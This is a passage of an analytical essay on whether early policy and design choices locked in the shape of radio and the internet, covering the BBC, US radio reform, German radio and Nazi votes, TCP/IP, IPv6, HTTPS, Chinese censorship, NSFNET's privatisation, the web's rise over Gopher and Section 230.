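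### The British company and the British corporation

Britain's Postmaster General had controlled wireless licences since 1904 and, unlike Hoover, could refuse them. In 1922 several manufacturers wanted to broadcast so that people would buy their radio sets. The Post Office wanted to avoid both the interference it saw in America and the trouble of choosing between firms, so it licensed a single broadcaster, the British Broadcasting Company, which the manufacturers owned jointly. Listeners paid ten shillings a year for a licence, and part of the money went to the company, which could not sell advertising time.

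In 1926 a government committee recommended that a public body take over broadcasting. On 1 January 1927 the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) replaced the company under a royal charter and kept the monopoly and the licence fee. Britain had again moved a private service into public hands, this time after only four years. The manufacturers had little reason to resist, because they made their money from selling radio sets.

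### Whether each country got what its politics favoured

Starr treats these decisions as constitutive choices that could have gone another way. A sceptic can answer that each country did what its politics already favoured. Americans distrusted government control of communications, and business-friendly Republicans held power throughout the 1920s. The British were used to a Post Office that ran the telegraph. Geography mattered too, since a few transmitters could cover Britain but not the United States, which is about thirty times its size.

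The objection about national character works better for radio than for the telegraph. In 1845 the American government was running a public telegraph while Britain had only private ones, the reverse of what national character would predict. The British habit of public control, which helps to explain the BBC in the 1920s, was itself partly the result of an earlier choice, the 1868 decision to nationalise the telegraph.

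Canada's example also weakens the objection. The country was as large as the United States, and many Canadians listened to American stations, but after an official inquiry it set up a public broadcaster in 1932 alongside private stations. The American reformers had asked for the same kind of independent inquiry and never got one.

Still, American radio probably would not have come to resemble the BBC even if the reformers had won in the Senate. The Wagner–Hatfield amendment would have passed there if ten senators had changed sides, but it would have left three-quarters of the channels open to commercial stations. McChesney suspects that the reformers would have had a much better chance if radio had arrived five or ten years later, when the New Deal and the new industrial unions had changed American politics. If he is right, the outcome could have been different but would still have been hard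 to steer, because nobody chose when radio would arrive.

People in each country also drew on the other's experience, so the two cases are not independent experiments. British officials were mindful of radio interference in the United States when they licensed a single broadcaster, and American reformers cited the British telegraph in arguing for their own bills.

### Later additions

Commercial television began in Britain in 1955, ending the BBC's television monopoly. A public authority owned the transmitters and supervised the regional companies, which sold advertising. Parliament left the BBC in place, with its licence fee and its ban on advertising.

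The United States moved in the other direction, towards more non-commercial broadcasting. Regulators reserved part of the new FM band for educational stations, and the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 created a corporation to pass federal money to non-commercial radio and television. Shepperd (2013) traces the groundwork for this system to the educational broadcasters who had organised before the 1934 Act and carried on after it. According to Campbell, educational stations made up 14 percent of radio stations at the start of 1994, and non-commercial stations made up 24 percent of television stations. The television figure was close to the quarter that Wagner and Hatfield had proposed. Educational and non-commercial stations had a much smaller share of the audience.

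New frequencies let Britain add commercial television and the United States add public broadcasting without taking channels from existing owners. British commercial television paid for itself. American public broadcasting was less secure because it needed money from Congress, which withdrew the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's federal funding in 2025.

Regulators also changed the commercial system in the 1940s, when the government made NBC give up one of its two networks, which became ABC. McChesney calls the battle that ended in 1934 the last great battle over American media, but Victor Pickard, in an interview for WNYC Studios' *What Radio Can Teach Internet*, describes another dispute over radio policy about a decade later.

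### Radio and votes in Germany

Comparing British and American politics can't tell us much about the effects of who controls radio, because the countries differed in too many other ways. Germany offers a better test, since the political content of its radio changed twice in a few years. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) describes three periods. Until 1929, German radio avoided politics. From 1929, the government used it to support the democratic republic and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took control of radio and used it to broadcast their propaganda.

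Adena and colleagues calculated radio signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor reception across five parliamentary elections between 1928 and March 1933. Following the same places over time controls for lasting differences between them, such as better reception in cities than in villages.

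Radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed when its political slant did. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2 percent. In March 1933, after five weeks in which Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times, they won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated share of about 41.0 percent without radio. That difference is roughly a quarter of their gain since the previous November.

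These totals are less certain than the reversal itself, because what would have happened in a country with no radio had to be estimated from differences between places. The 1933 election also took place amid violence and the arrest of Communist leaders, which may have affected cities and villages differently. But Adena and colleagues found that radio had no effect on outcomes from before it carried political news, as one would expect if the broadcasts were responsible.

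Radio's effect also depended on listeners' existing views. Later in the 1930s, Nazi broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong, but reduced them where it had been weak. These results are hard to explain if a medium has only one political effect, as a determinist would expect.

The German case also shows a danger in early steering. In the second half of 1932 the government brought the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler took over this centralised system a few months later and used it to keep every party off the air except his own and its coalition partner.

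## The internet's protocols and what they did and did not fix

Hitler could take over German radio within weeks because one ministry already controlled it. No single body controls the internet in that way. The American engineers who designed it in the 1970s wanted a network that would keep working when parts of it failed, and most of their basic rules are still in use fifty years later. The internet is therefore a good case for studying early choices that lasted and how much they determined its effects on society.

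### Packets and a simple network

A call on the old telephone network tied up a dedicated line for as long as it lasted. In the 1960s Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently worked out an alternative, packet switching. A computer breaks a message into small packets and sends each one separately over lines that many users share. The receiving computer then puts them back together. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET, in 1969.

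*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts how engineers then disagreed about how much the network itself should do. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies wanted "virtual circuits", which imitated the telephone system by setting up a connection before any data moved. The French engineer Louis Pouzin preferred datagrams, packets that travel independently without such a connection. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn drew on Pouzin's idea in the 1974 design that became TCP/IP, the internet's two basic protocols (rules for exchanging data).

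The Internet Protocol (IP) governs how packets are carried. Each packet begins with a header containing the sender's and recipient's addresses. Machines called routers read the recipient's address and pass the packet towards it, without keeping any record of the conversation it belongs to. Packets can get lost or arrive in the wrong order. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on the computers at the two ends, corrects both problems. The sender numbers the data, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender resends any missing parts.

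The network does one simple job, and the computers at its edge do the rest. If a router fails, the conversation can continue by another route, because the router held nothing that the two ends need. Anyone can also create a new service by writing software for the edge computers, without changing the routers. This design is somewhat inefficient. A typical header is 40 bytes, so sending a single typed character takes 41 bytes. In a packet with 1,000 bytes of data, though, the header adds only 4 percent. A packet lost near its destination also has to be sent again from its source.

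### What the designers put first

David Clark, one of the internet's main architects, set out the designers' aims in order of importance. According to Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, they wanted a network in which:

1. communication continues when networks or routers fail;
2. several types of service can run;
3. many kinds of network can take part;
4. different organisations can manage their own parts;
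5. costs are reasonable;
6. attaching a computer takes little effort;
7. somebody can account for the resources people use.

Clark wrote that a different order would have produced "an entirely different network architecture". The network was for military use, and in a war it matters more to keep messages moving than to know who used how much capacity. A network for business would have put accounting near the top, since companies have to send bills. (Accountability here means measuring use, not catching wrongdoers.)

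Security is not on the list. In a commentary added in 2013, Clark called this "somewhat odd" and noted that the original text contains no hint that failures might come from an attack. The design relies on the computers at the edge behaving well and offers few ways to control one that doesn't. The designers anticipated this problem in 1988 but, in Clark's words, "clearly had no view as to how to think about it". This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, because when the designers were free to build in protection, they didn't know what kind to build. Clark put security first when he drew up requirements for a new network around 2008.

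Clark also regrets leaving out longevity. In the mid-1970s somebody proposed variable-length addresses, which could have grown with the network. The designers chose a fixed length of 32 bits instead, because routers of the time struggled to read variable-length addresses at full speed, then about 1.5 megabits per second. This is good evidence that the choice was contingent, since the designers had a real alternative and rejected it because of a hardware limit that soon disappeared.

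### The standards that governments preferred

For most of the 1980s, TCP/IP looked likely to lose. In 1975 Cerf and Pouzin had submitted a datagram protocol to the international committee for telephone standards, whose engineers rejected it as risky and untested. Cerf gave up on international committees and went to work with Kahn at ARPA. Others began a new international effort in 1977, the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) project, under the International Organization for Standardization. They wanted standards that would let any company's computers communicate and so break the hold of IBM and the telephone monopolies.

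Almost every government outside the United States favoured OSI and regarded the internet as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). In the United States, the National Research Council advised the Defense Department in 1985 to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that used OSI from August 1990.

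Russell blames OSI's failure on its openness. Any interested party could join the committees, so rivals came with incompatible aims. Each standard also had to pass through four formal stages. Computer engineers wanted datagrams and telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the standards included both, which made them larger and more complicated. Cerf and Kahn worked with a small group of ARPA contractors. ARPA paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, and on 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, so everyone on the network had to switch. Companies could use TCP/IP for free, but had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards.

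The engineer Noel Chiappa largely accepts this account but thinks it overemphasizes committees. Chiappa (2013) calls TCP/IP's head start in users "really a Big Deal", because a network is more useful when more people use it. The same feedback helped QWERTY, though TCP/IP's early lead came partly from public money.

The contest between TCP/IP and OSI is mixed evidence on whether steering works. Governments failed to impose OSI as the world's network standard by decree, but TCP/IP was also a government project. ARPA had working software and a small network on which it could enforce a deadline, while OSI's backers were ordering people to buy something that was not yet ready. The outcome also stayed open for a long time, as OSI's adoption still looked inevitable in the mid-1980s, more than ten years after Cerf and Kahn published their design.

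### The claim that the flaws became locked in

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make a strong version of the early-choice claim in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written after Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on AI. The internet is one of their three main historical cases. They argue that the internet's first protocols suited a small community whose members trusted each other, and that the resulting weaknesses lasted.

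Bommasani and colleagues begin their history with a 1976 article that counted 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure. Twelve years after the article, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It was a worm, which copies itself from one computer to the next, and Morris could not stop it. Within a day it had infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. But policymakers dealt with individual incidents and did not change the network's structure. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, Bommasani and colleagues write, the flaws "had effectively become locked in".

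The evidence supports this conclusion less well than it seems to. The 1976 warning was about operating systems, and the internet did not yet exist. The worm spread by guessing passwords and exploiting mistakes in a mail program and other software on the machines it attacked. Programmers fixed those mistakes within days without changing TCP/IP, and a different protocol would not have made the mail program safe. The network's design still mattered, because it let any machine reach any other and had no way to isolate one that was causing harm.

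The report's cost figures are also hard to use. It says the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", then puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither figure separates losses due to the early design from losses any large computer network would suffer.

Attempts to change the internet's early design make it easier to judge whether that design is locked in. Engineers have tried two very large retrofits, one to give the internet more addresses and one to encrypt the web.

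### Thirty years of moving to longer addresses

IPv4, the version of IP then in use, had 32-bit addresses, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations. By 1990 engineers could see that this would not be enough, and they began to look for a successor. In 1992 some of the internet's leaders proposed a protocol from OSI. Russell describes how hundreds of engineers rebelled and threw the leaders out, and attributes the rebellion to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who sat on one of the internet's steering groups at the time, disputes that explanation. He argues that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance, and that the engineers rebelled because the leaders had chosen it before the community finished comparing the candidates.

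The engineers settled instead on IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses and otherwise changes little. APNIC (2025), the body that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, dates the first specification to December 1995. Its chief scientist, Geoff Huston, recalls that nobody in the early 1990s could imagine the move taking more than five years. In *What's going on with IPv6?*, Huston (2025) estimates that it will probably take fifty years in total.

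The internet had changed its addresses once before, on 1 January 1983, when it replaced the ARPANET's original 8-bit addresses, enough for 256 machines, in a single day. Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, explains why nobody can repeat this. No one now has the authority to set such a date for the whole internet. IPv6's 128-bit addresses also do not fit into IPv4's 32-bit address space, so a machine that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Networks that adopt IPv6 therefore have to keep running IPv4 until almost everyone else has moved.

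Meanwhile, network operators coped with the shortage by installing network address translators, which let a whole household or mobile network share one public address. A translator replaces each device's private address with the shared one and uses a number in the header, the port, to track which device should get the reply. By late 2024, about 20 billion devices were using some 3 billion IPv4 addresses, or roughly seven devices per address (APNIC, *The IPv6 transition*, 2024). Any operator can install a translator without waiting for others. IPv6 is no faster or safer than IPv4, so a company that already had enough addresses gained little by paying for it.

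Address translators also undid part of the original design. They keep records of connections inside the network, which routers were never supposed to do, and they make it harder for outsiders to reach a machine directly. The address length proved very hard to change, so people worked around it by giving up a principle the designers had cared about more.

### Five years of encrypting the web

In the 1990s most web pages travelled over HTTP, which sends everything as readable text. Anyone who controls a network along the route can read or change the page. HTTPS, the secure version, encrypts the traffic and uses a certificate to confirm that the browser has reached the right site. The browser company Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, at about the same time as IPv6 appeared, but for twenty years most pages did not use it.

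HTTPS then spread quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser that used HTTPS. The IPv6 figures are the share of Google's users who reach its services over IPv6. They come from the Internet Society's *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6* (York, 2015), *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone* (Ford, 2022) and *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026).

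| | IPv6 (share of Google's users) | HTTPS (share of page loads in Chrome) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8% (September) | 30–45% |
| 2020–21 | about 35% (spring 2021) | 95–99% (around 2020) |
| 2022 | 40% (April) | little change |
| 2025–26 | 50.1% (March 2026) | little change |

Other measurements of IPv6 adoption are lower. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts adoption at 42 percent of the world's users in April 2026, after weighting each country by its internet population. APNIC's figure was 0.5 percent in 2012 and 17.4 percent at the start of 2018. In 2024 APNIC extended the recent trend in a straight line and projected complete adoption in late 2045. Google's figures since 2022 point to about the same date.

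A website can adopt HTTPS on its own. It needs a certificate, which a new authority called Let's Encrypt began issuing automatically and for free in the mid-2010s. Browsers can use both HTTP and HTTPS, so a site that switches doesn't lose its visitors. Routers need no changes, because the computers at each end of the connection handle the encryption. The designers' decision to keep the network simple therefore made it easier to add the security they had left out.

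A few companies could also move most of the traffic to encryption. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) measured an internet provider's traffic and found that unencrypted pages and files fell from more than 90 percent of web data in 2013 to about 55 percent in 2016. Google and Facebook accounted for around 65 percent of the encrypted data. YouTube had switched to encryption in 2014 and Wikipedia in 2015.

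Browser makers can put pressure on the rest. In October 2026, Chrome began to ask all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives sites until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on an older type of key. After that, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors of sites that still use them. No company or government can set a deadline like this for IPv6, because thousands of network operators would have to do the work.

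Those operators have very different reasons to act. In India, where Reliance Jio built a huge new mobile network mainly on IPv6 because that was cheaper, 72 percent of Google's users have IPv6. In Spain, only 10 percent do. In both countries, the operators of older networks had already paid for IPv4 equipment and wanted to get full value from it. This installed base slows the move to IPv6, but how much depends on who owns it and what they would gain by changing.

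HTTPS closed one of the largest security gaps in the internet's original design some thirty years after the ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, when billions of people were already online. This shows that it was not too late to make the internet more secure. But HTTPS protects data only as it travels between a browser and a website. It doesn't fix faulty software or show whether a site is honest. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found early signs that criminals were getting free certificates for sites that spread malware or imitated well-known addresses.

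Forged sender addresses would better support Bommasani and colleagues' case. Routers deliver a packet without checking who sent it, so attackers can flood a victim with traffic that appears to come from somewhere else. Network operators have known for decades how to stop their own customers from doing this, but the operator bears the cost while others get the benefit, so some still don't do it. Both the incentives and the slow progress resemble those of IPv6.

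### The same protocols in China

Many people in the 1990s expected the internet's design to defeat censorship. The American programmer John Gilmore said that the network treats censorship as damage and routes around it. His remark turned the first goal on Clark's list into a political prediction. China has tested that prediction on a larger scale than any other country. Its networks use the same protocols as the rest of the internet, yet most people there cannot easily reach Google, Facebook, Wikipedia or the *New York Times*.

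Packets can get around a blockage only if another route exists. In 1996 the Chinese government required all international traffic to pass through state-approved gateways. Filters there discard packets addressed to banned machines and send false answers to computers that look up the addresses of banned sites. They can also break off a connection that contains a forbidden term by sending both ends a forged message to close it. The false answers and forged messages work because the original protocols did not check where such messages came from, so censors benefited from the same lack of security that criminals did.

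Inside China, the government relies mostly on companies to censor the internet. Rules issued in 2000 require them to remove forbidden content and keep records of their users, and a company that doesn't can lose its licence. Chinese platforms therefore employ large numbers of people to censor their users' posts. The United States made nearly the opposite choice in 1996, when Congress shielded platforms from most liability for what their users post.

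Encryption made internet filtering less precise but did not end it. After Wikipedia switched to HTTPS in 2015, China's filters could no longer detect which article someone was reading. The authorities responded by blocking the entire Chinese edition, and in 2019 they blocked all the other language editions too.

Many Chinese students know about software that gets around the filters. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much difference it makes. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and followed them for 18 months from late 2015. They gave a randomly chosen group free access to such software. For the first four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news, partly by offering small rewards for answering quiz questions about it.

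Free access by itself changed very little. Almost half of the students who got only the software never activated it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked news sites. The students who received encouragement started to read foreign news, and many continued after the rewards stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. More of them also planned to leave the country. They passed on a little of what they learned to their roommates.

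The experiment separates two explanations for the filters' success: lack of access and lack of interest. If students had badly wanted foreign news and been unable to get it, free software should have been enough. Instead, they had little interest until somebody gave them a reason to look, perhaps because growing up with censorship had left them unaware of what they were missing. When so few people seek out blocked news, a government can tolerate a filter that some of them get around. However, students at good universities in the capital are not typical of China, and people who had used an open internet before losing it might react differently.

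### What every machine has to share

The protocols fixed what all machines on the network must have in common, such as the layout of a packet, the length of an address and the way routers deliver packets without checking the sender. Changing any of these requires cooperation from very many people who may gain nothing from it. The protocols did not fix features that one party can change alone, such as whether a website encrypts its pages. They also contain no rules about who is responsible for what people publish or who owns the cables. The lack of a rule on ownership is why the US government could hand its part of the network over to private companies in the 1990s.

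China's controls still partly support the early-choice claim. In 1996, when the country had fewer than a million internet users, the government decided where international traffic could enter, and the later filters depended on that decision. This was a constitutive choice in Starr's sense, although it concerned the ownership of gateways rather than the protocols.

But Russia was able to impose such controls late. Its internet grew up with many independent providers and fairly little censorship. The government began a national blacklist of sites in 2012, when around half of Russians were already online, and a 2019 law made providers install filtering equipment throughout their networks. Russia managed this even though it had to equip many private networks, while China had needed to watch only a few gateways.

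## How rules of the 1990s opened the internet to business and protected platforms

While China was making its networks easier to monitor, the United States was giving up the part of the internet that its government ran. In the same few years, a European laboratory gave away the software of the World Wide Web, and Congress decided who should be legally responsible for what people post online. *To steer the future we must imagine a different past* (Misaligned Markets, 2026) argues that a world dominated by a few companies was never inevitable, but that events such as the closing of the government's network made it more likely.

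### A public network that barred most business

In the 1980s the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, set up a backbone network called NSFNET to carry long-distance traffic between the regional networks that connected universities. Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, ran it with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Monthly traffic grew about a thousandfold, from 85 million packets in January 1988 to 86 billion in November 1994, according to figures from NANOG (1995), a group of network operators.

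The National Science Foundation allowed only traffic that supported research and education on its network, NSFNET. Kesan and Shah, in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), give the example of the legal database Lexis, which could serve law students over the network but not Apple's lawyers. The foundation relied on users' honesty, and many broke the rule by sending personal email. As the foundation foresaw, the rule also encouraged companies to build private networks. In 1991 several private carriers set up an exchange to pass traffic to each other without using NSFNET.

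The government could let companies use the network without giving up its own role in it. IETF's *Commercialization of the Internet summary report* describes a 1990 workshop at which Stephen Wolff, the official in charge of NSFNET, distinguished commercialisation, which meant admitting commercial users and providers, from privatisation, which meant ending the government's role in providing or subsidising the network. The report also suggests paying the subsidy to users, who could then choose a private carrier.

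That same year the foundation privately took a large step towards commercialisation. Merit, IBM and MCI told Wolff in June that they were forming a non-profit company, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to run the backbone. In September Wolff agreed by letter that ANS could connect commercial users. The partners announced the company a week later without mentioning this permission. The public learned of the permission about a year later, after a competitor asked for the documents.

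ANS sold commercial service over lines that also carried the subsidised traffic, and at first it refused to join the private carriers' exchange on the usual terms. William Schrader, who ran a competing carrier, compared the deal to "giving a federal park to K-mart". The foundation's inspector general later found that officials had not documented their reasons for the decision and that nobody had reviewed it.

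At a congressional hearing in March 1992, when the internet had about 5 million users, Habermann, Hood and colleagues testified that the government's programme was for research and education, not general use (*Management of NSF Network*, 1992). The National Science Foundation therefore had little reason to keep running a network that people outside those fields also wanted to join. Later that year, Congress let the foundation's network carry commercial traffic if it made the network more useful to researchers and teachers.

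The foundation planned NSFNET's replacement more openly. It published a draft in June 1992 and received more than 240 pages of comments, largely from companies that feared all the work would go to a few firms. In the final design, competing private backbones met at four exchange points. The foundation switched NSFNET off on 30 April 1995, when the internet had 16 million users (Kende 2015, *Happy Birthday, Backbone*).

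### The alternatives to private ownership

Kesan and Shah find little public debate about whether to privatise the network. In 1989, Senator Al Gore introduced a bill under which the government would phase out its network once commercial ones could serve researchers. One telephone executive proposed a non-profit corporation to direct the network, but only for five years. Politicians disagreed mainly about who should pay at the start. Gore wanted federal funding for the first five years, then said in December 1992, just before becoming vice president, that private companies would pay for most of the network. On the day he said this, four telephone companies gave the Democratic Party a total of $90,000. The donations probably explain little about privatisation, since Gore had accepted private ownership three years earlier.

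In June 1994 Senator Daniel Inouye proposed a bill that would have required telecommunications networks to reserve up to 20 percent of their capacity for free use by schools, libraries, public broadcasters, other non-profit groups and local governments (Behrens, 1994, *Inouye bill would reserve capacity on infohighway*). The proposal closely resembled the 1934 amendment that would have reserved a quarter of American radio channels.

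Kesan and Shah write that everybody dismissed Inouye's proposal, but reports from the time contradict them. Dozens of organisations backed it, including the National Education Association and the US Catholic Conference. The telephone companies took it seriously enough to prepare testimony against it. Current's *Inouye bill gets raves, but powerful telecom firms hold their tongues* quotes their claim that it would deprive them of capacity worth $100 billion. In August a Senate committee put a weaker version into its main telecommunications bill. According to Current's *Senate trims 'public lane' on infopike* (1994), this version reserved at most 5 percent of capacity, and users would have had to pay the extra cost. The Association of College & Research Libraries listed the telecommunications bill among those that failed that session.

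Public ownership of the backbone had little chance by then, because private carriers could already do without NSFNET. The terms of private ownership were less settled, as Inouye's near-success shows. The foundation set no general rules for how backbones exchanged traffic, and Kesan and Shah argue that this helped a few large carriers keep out competitors. Congress or the regulators could still have added such rules after NSFNET was switched off in 1995.

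### Why the web beat Gopher

In the early 1990s many people navigated the internet with Gopher, a program that showed menus of files stored on computers around the world. A six-person team at the University of Minnesota released it in April 1991. Tim Berners-Lee's web, from the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, instead put links inside the documents. In March 1992 Berners-Lee suggested combining the two systems, but MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) recounts that Mark McCahill, who led the Minnesota team, looked at the web and declined.

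In early 1993 the university announced that businesses would have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars to use Gopher. Many users had contributed code for free and felt betrayed. The team answered in March that budgets were shrinking and that the university needed something in return for its support. On 30 April, by contrast, CERN gave up all rights to the web's basic browser, server and shared code, as Smith and Flückiger explain in *Licensing the Web*.

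Bob Alberti, one of Gopher's programmers, told MinnPost that the licensing fee "socially killed Gopher". Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* reports that Berners-Lee also gave the fee a lot of weight. But traffic figures from 1993 make it hard to believe that licensing started the web's rise.

| 1993 | The web's share of packets on NSFNET |
|---|---|
| January | 0.002% |
| April | 0.066% |
| May | 0.143% |
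| June | 0.276% |
| Late in the year | about 1% (of all internet traffic) |

Lee gives the January figure. In *Latest NSFnet trends*, Berners-Lee (1993) passed on a message that gives the April and May figures. Wiggins (1993) gives the June figure in *PS chart*, and the last figure comes from CERN.

The web was already growing quickly before CERN released the software. Its share grew 33-fold in the three months before the release and about fourfold in the two months after. The slowdown doesn't mean that the release had no effect, because growth from almost nothing is usually fast. Gopher kept growing after the university announced the fee. In June it still generated more than four times as many packets as the web, and by April 1994 it had almost 7,000 known servers. Lee dates the web's decisive lead in growth to around the middle of that year, and warns that packet counts exaggerate the web's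 use because a web page usually consists of several files.

The Mosaic browser explains more of Gopher's decline than Gopher's fees for businesses do. A supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois released Mosaic in early 1993. It showed pictures within the text and could also open Gopher sites, so people could switch without losing access to them. Mosaic became a commercial product too, which suggests that charging businesses didn't by itself put people off. Gopher's programmers never got extra funding and still had to answer their university's computer help line.

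CERN's decision probably mattered more for what the web became after it had won than for its winning. Nobody could later demand a fee for the software CERN had given away, so companies could build on it without fearing an announcement like Minnesota's. For the next version, CERN switched to an open licence, which CERN's *Twenty years of a free, open web* calls a surer way to spread the software. CERN gave the software away partly because of the kind of institution it was. CERN Courier traces the decision to the laboratory's founding, and CERN's convention requires it to make its results generally available.

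### Two rulings that discouraged moderation

As more people went online, American courts had to decide when a service was liable for its customers' words. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a company sued the online service CompuServe for carrying a newsletter that it said had defamed it. An outside contractor wrote the newsletter, and CompuServe did not read it before subscribers could. A federal judge compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand, which is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that it is distributing something defamatory. The judge ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the alleged defamation.

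Its competitor Prodigy wanted to be suitable for families. It published guidelines, screened messages for offensive language and had volunteers who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on one of Prodigy's message boards, and the firm sued. A New York state court ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that this control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, which can be liable for a defamatory statement even without a warning. (Two of Stratton Oakmont's leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

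Under these rulings, a service that deleted some harmful messages might be liable for every one it missed, while a service that never reviewed messages was safer. Neither ruling bound courts across the country, but together they gave companies a reason not to moderate.

### Section 230 and the judges who widened it

Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote what became Section 230 mainly to undo the Prodigy ruling. Congress passed it in 1996 as part of a large telecommunications law. Under its central sentence, no online service or user can be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. The section does not affect federal criminal law or copyright law.

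The reasoning in *Cubby* implied that a service could be liable for a defamatory post once somebody had told it about the post. The statute doesn't mention distributors such as newsstands, so it was unclear whether that was still true.

A court answered that question in Kenneth Zeran's case. In April 1995, days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, somebody posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements gave the first name and telephone number of Zeran, who lived in Seattle and had nothing to do with them. At the worst point, Zeran received an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but others appeared.

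Zeran argued that AOL, like a newsstand, was a distributor and could be held liable once it had been warned. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that distributors are a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after the warning. The judges reasoned that liability after notice would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed the ruling, so a platform could knowingly leave a defamatory post online without being liable for it.

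The statute's wording would have allowed the court to accept Zeran's reading. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that judges had stretched the protection too far. The Supreme Court could have interpreted the statute in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case on other grounds. An appeals court therefore made one of the most important choices about American platforms by interpreting a statute that Congress could have amended at any time.

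The Clinton administration made this approach official policy in July 1997 with its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. It told governments to avoid unnecessary restrictions and to keep any necessary rules simple, predictable and minimal. The document bound neither Congress nor the courts, and NSFNET had closed two years earlier, so it mostly confirmed an existing direction. It had more influence abroad, where American negotiators used it to argue against new restrictions and taxes on online trade.

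### Europe's different rule and the same companies

Many people credit Section 230 with creating today's internet, and Jeff Kosseff's 2019 history of the law is titled *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. One way to test this claim is to compare the United States with Europe. Under the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that hosts other people's material is protected only while it doesn't know that the material is illegal, and it must act quickly once it finds out. Governments may not require it to monitor everything it hosts. This is close to the rule that Zeran had asked for.

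American companies came to dominate the internet in Europe anyway. In April 2023 the European Commission named the 19 online platforms and search engines with the most users in the EU. American organisations owned 16 of them, Chinese companies owned two, and only one, the fashion retailer Zalando, was European-owned.

A defender of the strong claim can reply that the American companies grew up under Section 230 and were already large when they expanded into Europe. On this view, the list shows that weaker protection left Europe with few platforms of its own. Comparing countries can't rule this out, but American copyright law helps test the claim within one country, because Section 230 never covered copyright. Since 1998, platforms have had to remove infringing material after a proper notice to be protected from damages. YouTube grew enormously under that rule, even though users uploaded a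 lot of copied video and the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. China's platforms also became huge while their government held them responsible for users' posts, though it kept out many of their foreign competitors.

So a platform did not need broad immunity to become dominant. American companies also had a large home market, plenty of venture capital and services that became more useful as more people joined. Section 230 probably mattered more for what platforms carried and for small sites, which can't afford to investigate every complaint or defend a long lawsuit.

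### Attempts to add responsibility later

In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 to allow more lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. The online marketplace Craigslist closed its personal advertisements rather than risk liability. Yet the Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once. The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, took another approach. Since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours after the person shown reports that they were published without consent. The act thus applies to these images the kind of notice-based rule that the *Zeran* court had rejected for defamation.

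The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept the protection that hosts received in 2000 and added duties. Platforms must explain why they remove a post and must let users appeal. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstacles for researchers.

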